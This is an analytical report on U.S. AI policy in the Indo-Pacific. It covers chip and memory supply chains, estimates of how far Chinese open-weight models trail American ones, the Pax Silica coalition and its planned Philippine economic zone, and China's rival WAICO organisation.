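# The Indo-Pacific in U.S. AI Policy and the Competition over Frontier AI

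## The Indo-Pacific's place in AI production and U.S. policy

In U.S. policy, the Indo-Pacific is the region that runs from India through Southeast Asia to Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Pacific. Factories there make most of the advanced chips and memory used in modern artificial intelligence. Data centres there rent computing power to companies from elsewhere, and many of the world's engineers and AI users live there. China, the only full-scale U.S. competitor in AI, is also in the region, so American AI policy has to deal with suppliers and customers whose biggest neighbour is a U.S. rival.

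Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. The developer then runs the finished model to answer users' requests. Both steps use compute, processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. An AI service needs chips, data centres to house them, cloud companies that rent out the capacity, a model, and an application that people can use. Policymakers call these layers the AI stack.

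The makers of Claude and GPT keep their models' weights private and let customers use the models over the internet, which means they can also withdraw access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Open-weight models appeal to governments that want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country itself controls, because the maker cannot take back the weights once a government has a copy. These governments disagree on whether sovereign AI requires a domestic model or only domestic control of data and use. The largest open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026, fills about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months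 behind* describes set-ups for it that range from eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors to 64 or more AI chips. A country without such a cluster can download the model but will still have to rent compute to run it.

### Who supplies each layer

Taiwan makes the advanced chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, has more than 11 times as much capacity for chips below 7 nanometres as China's Huawei and SMIC have at 7 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips). This figure comes from *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a comparison of the American and Chinese positions by the research firm Rhodium Group, with data to mid-2026.

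AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data fast enough to keep them busy. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85% of the market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. The United States bans sales of this memory to China, and the ban may limit China's output of AI chips more than its shortage of processors does. Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese factories could produce the processor part of 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027 on pessimistic assumptions and of more than 6 million on generous ones. How many of those become finished products depends on whether the Chinese memory maker CXMT can mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which it has not yet proved it can do.

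Japan's role comes earlier in the supply chain, making machines and chemicals that chip factories use. Foreign toolmakers, including Japan's Tokyo Electron, still supply about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment, but Chinese competitors are putting that share under pressure. In the last quarter of 2025, the Chinese firm Naura overtook Tokyo Electron to become the third-largest seller in China of chipmaking tools other than lithography machines.

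Malaysia and Singapore host data centres, but their share of world capacity is small. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Rhodium Group cites, put 75% of global AI compute in the United States and 15% in China as of April 2025, leaving 10% for all other countries combined. Malaysia and Singapore matter more than their share suggests because a Chinese lab can remotely use American chips in a Southeast Asian data centre without importing them.

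India has more engineers and users than any other country open to American firms, and it now wants data centres as well. The AI data centres that companies have announced there since 2025 would draw nearly 20 gigawatts if all were built, which is far from certain. Australia contributes minerals, but China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open, according to the International Energy Agency, so Australian ore will not reduce China's dominance before the 2030s.

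### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models, by the most recent estimate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a score of 323 and was 177 days behind, so a buyer who wants open weights and top performance will at present choose a Chinese product.

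A lag counted in days can grow just because time passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Analysts still use time because the raw scores are even harder to interpret. On the index Raschka used, Kimi scores about 8% below the American leader, Claude Fable 5.2. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores of 47 for Kimi and 65 for Claude on another index from the same firm, which puts Kimi about 28% behind.

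Other tests show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average overall gap between open and closed models at four months in early 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2.

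The longest estimate of China's lag comes from the U.S. government. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates a capability θᵢ for each model *i* and a difficulty δⱼ for each task *j*. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and measured the lag as the time between the Chinese and American capability curves.

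DeepSeek's own tests had rated V4 Pro equal to American models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers cannot see. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private software engineering test, they scored 44% and 78%. The private tests deserve more weight because developers can choose which results to publish and public questions can end up in training data.

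In late 2026, that leaves Chinese models about three months behind American ones on broad public tests and six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. The gap may be growing, and Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of up to nine months if Chinese labs lose rented chips and can no longer train on the outputs of American models. All of these figures compare publicly available models and exclude any that labs in either country have not released.

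### Two theories of the competition

How much those months matter depends on what one thinks the competition is about. One school holds that a lead at the frontier decides it. In this view, the best model can do things that the second-best cannot, and some of these give an immediate advantage. The standard example is Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws without human help. Until Chinese models catch up, Chinese engineers cannot find and repair the same flaws, which Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security firm 360, calls "one-way transparency". The most capable models also win the most lucrative business customers, and labs have started to use them to build their successors, so a short lead might grow. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, also quotes a safety argument from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that democracies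 can slow down dangerous development only by as much as they are ahead.

If this is right, compute is the resource to compete for, and the United States is winning. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Those spending figures come from Kyle Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). Testifying to a House committee on 16 April, Chan granted that the American advantage would be decisive if the race were only for compute and human-level AI, but argued that Chinese policymakers are mostly focused on efficiency, adoption and physical AI. Chinese labs make their models more efficient by using only a fraction of the parameters for each word and compressing the models to run on fewer chips. They encourage adoption by giving the weights away; Airbnb's customer-service agent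 relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Physical AI means putting models into cars, drones and robots, which China already has the factories to build. One company, Unitree, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. On this theory, the winner is whoever's technology the rest of the world builds on, so a nearly free model that is four months old may do better than the best one.

Chan supports export controls on advanced chips but expects less of them than the first school does. The controls slowed Chinese labs in the near term, but they also pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers. Those suppliers had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023.

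Rhodium Group sides with the adoption theory and tries to quantify it. Its analysts widened the stack to eight layers, to include minerals, electricity, telecom networks and devices. They then compared China with a bloc they call the G7+, which consists of the G7 countries, the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Norway, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | Rhodium Group's verdict | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
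| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | By 2030 China could power 280 GW of data centres with U.S. hardware, more than double the U.S. figure; about 110 GW after allowing for less efficient Chinese chips |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | TSMC's capacity below 7 nm is over 11 times that of Huawei and SMIC at 7 nm |
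| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | U.S. firms outspent Chinese ones 10 to 1 on data centres in 2025 |
| AI models | Parity | Chinese models have trailed by 3 to 14 months since 2023, but had 41% of 2025 downloads on the Hugging Face platform, against 31% for U.S. models |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018 |
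| Connected devices | China dominant | China had 47% of smartphone exports in 2023 |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | 37 U.S. business-software vendors earn over $1 billion a year; no Chinese vendor does |

The verdicts are based on market shares, which the analysts converted to a scale of 0 to 4 and averaged within each layer. Averaging hides chokepoints such as germanium, which has a tiny market but is needed for the optical fibre in every data centre. China produces about 79% of it. The scores also depend on how countries are grouped. No G7+ member, including the United States, could match the bloc's scores alone, and the bloc does not include India, Malaysia or Singapore. Rhodium Group sees the contest over networks as still open in the markets outside both blocs, especially India and Southeast Asia.

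The energy row shows how easily such comparisons mislead. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, objects that power stations do not make up for missing chips, and that much talk of Chinese advantages mistakenly treats "resources as useful capabilities". Rhodium's analysts agree about the chips and argue only that electricity will not be what holds China back.

The adoption figures need the same care. Seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to a Mozilla study reported by Tom's Hardware. But closed models earned 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025, the latest period with a published figure. Downloads are also a weak form of influence, because a company can switch models far more easily than it can replace its hardware. For the adoption theory to hold, Chinese firms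 would have to turn users of free models into customers for Chinese clouds and chips. They have not done so yet. Huawei tried to place small numbers of AI chips in Thailand, Malaysia and the Gulf, but Rhodium Group reports that these efforts fizzled under the threat of an American reaction. The frontier theory has better evidence for now, but part of that evidence is the chip shortage, which China is spending heavily to end.

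### From the Paris speech to the AI Action Plan

The second Trump administration inherited a policy based on the frontier theory. The Biden administration had restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.

Vice President JD Vance signaled the change of tone at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. *Trump's AI strategy puts the Indo-Pacific at a crossroads* (2025), published in The Strategist by an Australian security institute, identifies four messages from Vance. He said that the United States would keep its lead in every layer from semiconductors to applications, that other governments should stop "handwringing" about safety and "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, that disinformation was a matter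 for open debate, and that AI would create jobs. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. The U.S. position was awkward for Asian governments that had followed the earlier summits on AI safety, one of which was held in Seoul. The article urged Japan, India, Australia, South Korea and Singapore to write their own regional compact rather than take rules from either side.

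The AI Action Plan of July 2025 turned this attitude into a programme. One of its main pillars is international, and Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* lists that pillar's priorities: selling the American AI stack to friendly countries, tightening export controls, resisting China's influence in international organisations, and working with other governments on national security risks. An executive order on AI exports accompanied the plan. The plan includes elements of both theories. It keeps the controls, but it also concedes, as Chan noted with approval, that a lack of good American open models gives China a channel to the rest of the world. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, the plan also directed the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models, which is why the government measures the gap. In the following months, officials' international work focused mostly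 on exports.

Washington has used three tools in the Indo-Pacific, the oldest of which is export control. An export control requires a government licence before a good, a piece of software or a technology may go to certain places or people. Each licence covers a named item and a named recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for AI chips and can grant a licence application, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules also apply to American technology outside the United States, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia may need a licence from Washington to enter a data centre in Malaysia.

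Promotion is the use of diplomacy and public finance to help American companies sell the stack abroad. It is in tension with control, because every refusal or sudden restriction gives customers a reason to doubt the supplier. The Atlantic Council describes partner governments' fear that Washington could one day force a diplomatic agreement by using a "kill switch" on AI systems they depend on. The United States has also combined the two tools by making trade deals conditional on a partner's alignment with its export controls.

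Coalitions are the newest of the three, and the argument for them is scale. China has a protected home market and enormous factories. Rhodium Group judges that no Western market, including the American one, is large enough to support a rival supply chain from minerals to devices, and that only allies who pool their orders and production could do it. Pooling would be a large commitment for the allies, several of which also sell to China.

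## The Pax Silica coalition on AI supply chains

Pax Silica is the main U.S. coalition on AI. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed it. The name combines "pax," Latin for peace, with silica, the mineral from which chipmakers get silicon. Seven governments signed the founding declaration at a summit in Washington: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

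The text of the Pax Silica Declaration accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The declaration's signatories want to work together on eight parts of the technology supply chain: software, frontier models, networks, compute and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, transport, minerals processing and energy. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect investors from dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technologies and infrastructure. The declaration does not name China, but *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (Simanjuntak, 2026) treats it as the obvious target.

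Nearly every sentence in the text stops short of a promise. The signatories "encourage", "believe", "seek" and "support". They come closest to a commitment when they say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. That wording left Washington free to suspend foreign access to two Anthropic models six months later. The text sets no deadlines, budgets or purchasing targets, and it creates no secretariat or enforcement mechanism.

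Japan endorsed Pax Silica separately, in a joint statement with the United States dated 11 December 2025, the day before the summit. Tokyo linked the project to recent U.S.–Japan memorandums on critical minerals, shipbuilding, and science and technology. The two governments also spoke of approaching other partners across the Indo-Pacific together. It became usual for countries to combine the vague common text with a separate understanding with Washington.

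### Members and absentees

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, and India followed in February. Finland and Sweden had also joined by April, when the Philippines became the thirteenth signatory, according to the Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica seen breaking ground in LEC by 2028* (2026). At the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June, Helberg announced nine more signatories: the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. They brought the total to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

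Other counts differ. Helberg's 22 left out Norway, which The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* lists as a member. The State Department named ten new signatories that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF, puts the total at 25 in August. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* counts 24 countries on the State Department's website in September. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

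These last three figures are consistent if the EU counts as a signatory but not as a country, and if Taiwan, which has not signed, is excluded. The best total for August 2026 is therefore 25 signatories, 24 countries plus the EU. Paraguay joined in October, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU* (2026), bringing the total to at least 26.

Six of the signatories, apart from the United States, are in the Indo-Pacific. Five of them also signed a second declaration in San Francisco in November.

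| Indo-Pacific government | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| India | Signed February 2026 | Signed |
| Philippines | Signed April 2026 | Not signed |
| Taiwan | Endorsed its principles in January 2026 without signing | Not signed |
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia | Not signed; each has a trade agreement with the United States | Not signed |
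| Thailand, Vietnam | Not signed | Not signed |

Most of Southeast Asia has stayed out of Pax Silica. Malaysia and Cambodia signed binding trade agreements with the United States that cover critical minerals in October 2025, and Indonesia signed one in February 2026. Simanjuntak, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, argues that these agreements give the three countries much of what Pax Silica offers, such as investment and market access, without a public show of alignment against China. By this reasoning, a government should join Pax Silica only if it gets something that a bilateral deal cannot provide, as the Philippines did with an industrial zone.

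Singapore's decision to sign is harder to explain. In a 2026 survey by the research institute ISEAS, 66.3% of Singaporean respondents chose China over the United States when forced to pick one, up from 47.1% a year earlier. In the Philippines, 76.8% chose the United States. Simanjuntak argues that Singapore trades heavily with China but relies on American security ties, and that signing a declaration with no obligations is an easy way to balance the two. If so, Singapore became a founding signatory partly because the declaration is non-binding.

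She also considers whether the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, could bargain with Washington together. They might ask for minerals to be processed in their own countries, or for notice before the United States restricts a frontier model. But the Philippines and Indonesia have most of the region's critical minerals, and so most of its leverage, and both have good reason to make their own deals first.

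### Taiwan's place outside the list

The largest gap in the membership is Taiwan, whose factories make the advanced chips on which the project depends. At a regular round of economic talks in Washington on 27 January 2026, Taiwanese and American officials signed a joint statement in which Taiwan endorsed the declaration's principles. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Helberg called it a "major milestone" but gave no date for full membership. A month earlier, he had asked a Taiwan-based reporter for room to let "sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis".

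The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so the parties to the statement were the two offices that handle relations in place of embassies. This arrangement was probably chosen because it let Taiwan accept the same principles as the members without any of them having to sign a document alongside it, which Beijing would have treated as a step towards recognition. Taiwan still takes part in meetings. Its deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, attended the June summit, and Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) describes Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant" there. Because the declaration is not binding, Taiwan loses little in practice by not having signed, but it would lose more if the members began to make decisions in groups open only to signatories.

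### The AI Opportunity statement of June 2026

The June summit also produced a text on AI policy itself, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Thirty-five governments signed it, including some outside the coalition, such as Bahrain. It opens with a passage on the "physical backbone" of AI, from minerals to chip factories, and then sets out three priorities: regulation, broad cooperation and private industry.

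On regulation, the signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment" and aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". This wording is milder than the summary by MLex, a regulatory news service, which described it as a commitment to growth over strict rules. The signatories do not criticise strict rules or ask anyone to repeal a law, so a government with a demanding AI law could sign without contradicting its own policy. They refer to safety only in the hope that people will be able to build "secure and trusted AI ecosystems", and do not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities, reporting accidents or keeping humans in control.

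The statement matters more as diplomacy, because sixteen months after declining to sign the Paris declaration, the United States had 35 signatures on its own text. Helberg told the delegates that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". That same month, Washington had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models, and reporters at the summit asked about the cutoff.

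The signatories cover compute under private industry, where they "intend to work together" to enable investment in data centres, expand access to compute and advance trusted models, both open and closed. They do not specify an amount of money or a number of chips. They also do not mention American export controls, so a country waiting for a licence to import Nvidia processors gains no new claim to one.

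The export clause is the most tentative, and it does not commit any signatory to financing exports. Under broad cooperation, alongside joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, the signatories will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack, including trusted connectivity". The plural "our" is a small concession to the partners. The 2025 AI Action Plan was about selling the American stack, whereas this wording leaves room for a Japanese network supplier or a Korean memory maker to sell as part of the package. "Trusted connectivity" presumably means telecom equipment from companies other than Huawei and ZTE.

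### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Five were Indo-Pacific partners: Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and India. The others were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration focuses on protection, whereas the June statement focused on growth. The signatories affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security and agree on two definitions. Tulsa Today reprinted their full text with a note from the State Department.

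The signatories first define sensitive technologies, which include the goods, software, materials, knowledge and components essential to AI supply chains, and the means of producing them. An item counts as sensitive if "hostile actors" who stole or otherwise obtained it would gain a "meaningful" military or intelligence advantage or could put undue economic pressure on the signatories. It also counts if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously endanger the signatories' economic or national security.

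The part of the definition about economic leverage covers much more than weapons. A method of refining rare earths may have no direct military use, but a country that controlled it could put pressure on everyone who needs magnets. The definition does not list specific items, and a customs officer could not stop a shipment based on a word like "meaningful". Each signatory would still have to turn the definition into its own rules, and there is no common body to settle disagreements between them.

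The definition of critical infrastructure covers the ports, transport networks and communications networks that AI supply chains depend on, the energy and IT systems behind them, and the online platforms that coordinate them. The harms are disruption, degradation, hostile control, and exposure of the data passing through these systems. A port that works perfectly could therefore still be a problem if a rival government can read its cargo records.

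To put this into practice, the signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- AI adoption in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", which the published text leaves undefined
- AI security and resilience

Delegates discussed what these groups might deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM. That would mean first results by about May 2027.

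The text uses "super intelligence", which has been the Trump administration's term for all AI since September 2026. A footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence, which hints at some awkwardness among the partners.

China objected the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and opposed "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). China was already recruiting members for WAICO, its own AI organisation, and a draft American letter would tell Pax Silica's members to choose between the two.

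Only ten of about 26 governments signed in San Francisco, most likely because Washington did not ask the rest. India became the tenth signatory of the original declaration in February, and the first ten, listed in News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026), are the same ten that signed in San Francisco. If the others had refused on the merits, the split would probably not have followed the order in which governments joined. The State Department also called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", and in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Erez Askal, who heads Israel's national AI directorate, spoke of a milestone for the "founding alliance".

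It is less clear why Washington stopped there. Ten governments can agree on wording faster than 26, especially when the 26 include the EU. But a text on safeguarding sensitive technology is much weaker without Taiwan and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

### The planned zone in the Philippines

The coalition's most concrete project is an "economic security zone" in New Clark City, about 100 kilometres north of Manila. It would cover 4,000 acres (about 1,620 hectares) and be used for processing minerals and making components for chips and AI hardware. The Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), a state body that redevelops former military bases, is negotiating for the Philippines. On 9 April 2026 it offered Helberg the land for a "coordination office", rent-free for two years while the two sides plan the site.

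The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the zone would operate under American common law and that American staff would have diplomatic immunity. The BCDA's chief executive, Joshua Bingcang, disputed this in May, when Helberg came to inspect the site. "That's their request, but we did not agree to that," he said, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH rejects US bid for diplomatic immunity, American law coverage*. Philippine law would apply, through the BCDA's charter and an act that lets foreigners, who may not own land, lease it. Since 2025, these leases have been allowed to run for up to 99 years.

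Helberg has disputed the press reports as taken out of context, according to *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the Economic Anchor of the US-Philippine Alliance* (Munoz, 2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with Bingcang's account, which confirms that the Americans made the request. By November, Philippine officials expected to include a clause preserving sovereignty over the site and ruling out immunity for foreign employees.

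The Philippine constitution allows foreign military bases, troops or facilities only under a treaty the Senate has agreed to. The government regards the zone as purely industrial and wants to avoid any vote in Congress. A Manila Times column on Newswav, *Legal and sovereignty questions*, argues that whether this position holds depends on what the site turns out to contain. Nobody can check that yet, because neither government has published the draft. In *Make Pax Silica deal public*, Rosete (2026) reported a demand to release every provision on territory, jurisdiction, tax, regulatory exemptions and security.

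Bingcang told a Senate hearing on 14 August that the Philippines would provide land and private investors would pay for the rest, including power and water. Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026) reported that the investors had not submitted a development plan by then. The BCDA nonetheless forecasts up to 180 billion pesos (about $3 billion) in annual revenue and nearly 200,000 jobs. The forecast deserves little weight without a plan or a confirmed tenant. Bingcang said in September that the government would start to court firms such as Apple, Nvidia and TSMC only after the agreement was signed, according to Gulf News' *Apple, Nvidia, TSMC on Philippines wish list* (2026).

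Rafael Munoz, a Philippine Army officer writing for the Pacific Forum, thinks most of the American companies that visited with Helberg are years away from manufacturing abroad. He sees more immediate promise in Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics assembler, whose chairman also came. But assembly employs the most people in the business and keeps the smallest share of the value, and the Philippines already does a lot of it. The Philippine government wants the zone to lead to design work and mineral processing.

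Electricity may be the harder constraint. Munoz puts the zone's needs at 5,000 megawatts, while peak demand on the whole Luzon grid is 13,000 to 14,000. Philippine industry pays about 35% more per kilowatt-hour than industry in Vietnam. A planned 500-megawatt solar project would cover a tenth of the zone's needs, and less at night unless its batteries are very large. Unless the zone builds its own power supply, a project meant to reduce dependence on China would also rely on the national grid operator, which is 40% owned by China's State Grid Corporation.

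The two governments had hoped to sign the framework agreement in November, when Donald Trump was due in Manila. On 3 November Bingcang said that "nothing is finalized", in the Daily Tribune's *No firm timeline for Pax Silica deal* (2026). The next day the presidential palace said it was waiting for an American reply to the draft and that talks on how to govern the zone were continuing. A week later, in *Philippines, US may sign Pax Silica AI hub framework within 2026* (2026), trade undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo blamed only the crowded diplomatic calendar and said there were "no substantive issues", though the unsettled governance structure seems to be one. The governments did not sign the agreement during Trump's visit, and it was still unsigned as of 19 November. Rodolfo expected a signing by the end of the year, while Bingcang was preparing to leave for another agency.

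Opposition has grown during the wait. Part of the site is home to Aeta, an indigenous people of Luzon. The BCDA's first survey covered only 10 of the 1,620 hectares and found about 200 residents in 40 structures, so the final number could be much higher. The Daily Tribune's *Philippines awaits US response on Pax Silica deal, Palace says* (2026) reported that the palace has promised relocation sites and financial help. Some Aeta want the project cancelled, and farmers also fear for their land. The BCDA told the August hearing that it had not finished consulting the affected communities.

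CEC Philippines' *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026) objects to the zone on environmental grounds. The group expects new mining across the country, heavy water use, and contaminated wastewater from chip factories, with foreign companies taking most of the profit. Some of its argument concerns data centres, but Philippine officials have since said that the zone will not have any, according to Head Topics' *Philippines says Pax Silica deal not to be signed at ASEAN Summit* (2026). Chip and mineral plants would still need large amounts of water and power.

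Human Rights Watch estimates, cited in Docot (2026), *Marcos*, that about 6,000 people joined demonstrations in Manila around Trump's visit and that police detained at least 245. The protests have not changed the government's position, but they have made a quiet signing harder. Supporters answer that the country has a rare opportunity. The Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* argues that the Philippines can offer American defence buyers a supply chain free of Chinese capital and technology more credibly than its neighbours, which depend heavily on both.

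### Critics and defenders

Bean lists the usual complaints about Pax Silica: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out obvious partners such as Canada and Mexico. He still defends it as the best available way to pursue a policy that both American parties support.

The charge that Pax Silica lacks focus is easy to support. In June alone, Helberg announced a platform called PaxPass to speed trusted cargo through customs, a training programme with Stanford University called the Foundry School, and plans for an economic security zone in Kazakhstan. PaxPass will start in Panama, with $50 million of American aid. The platform may help track shipments of chips and minerals, but that sum is too small to shift a supply chain. Bean replies that AI depends on so many inputs, from undersea cables to electricity, that any serious effort has to be broad.

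He also thinks the American-centred design is an advantage. Washington has a common declaration for everyone and a separate deal with each partner, so it can ask each for what that country does best. This is a good argument from Washington's perspective, but it means that every partner negotiates alone with a much larger one, which Simanjuntak hopes ASEAN might avoid. Helberg has pointed to Israel and the United Arab Emirates as proof that the initiative does not serve American interests alone, since both built strong technology sectors with American technology, though they had done much of that before Pax Silica existed.

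Because its terms are not binding, the coalition has members that a treaty would have kept out. Israel and Qatar have deeply hostile relations, yet both signed the same declaration, which Helberg presents as a diplomatic achievement in itself. But the case for a coalition depends on allies pooling their orders and production, and none of the three texts commits a signatory to buy or build anything.

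Bean wants to see the missing commitments by the coalition's first anniversary in December 2026, whether investments, advance contracts to buy minerals, the start of construction on a project, or money from Congress. The Philippine zone was the best candidate, but Paraguay has moved faster, with an agreement for the American company Crusoe Energy and a local partner to build a data centre there. The agreement was signed shortly before Paraguay joined Pax Silica, and the country attracts data-centre companies with cheap hydroelectric power, which it had without the coalition.

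## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the U.S. demand to choose

China was planning an AI organisation before Pax Silica existed. President Xi Jinping put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and a year later Beijing added a plan to give developing countries AI infrastructure and expertise, according to the magazine India's World. In Shanghai in July 2025, the same month as the American AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) describes the Chinese plan as a thirteen-point road map built on multilateral cooperation.

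American officials wrote their plan with friendly buyers in mind, while Chinese officials addressed theirs to the Global South, loosely the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. They promised to help these countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) identifies this phrase as a link between the plan and the organisation that followed.

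### The founding agreement

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report carried by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. His endorsement helps China present WAICO as a supplement to the UN rather than a rival.

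WAICO's two main organs are a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out, according to a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers. Any state may apply to join. Pax Silica has no secretariat, so on paper WAICO has the more formal structure.

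WAICO has three priorities. The first is capacity building, which covers training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that want AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage members to build open-source software together. Most of the suppliers will presumably be Chinese, since few other members develop advanced AI. The third priority is to support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

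The agreement also gives WAICO a role in technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of post-Soviet communications agencies, lists harmonising standards and making systems compatible among WAICO's main functions. This role could matter more than the training. If a ministry bases its purchasing rules on test methods and data formats that Chinese firms already use, those firms will have an advantage in later tenders.

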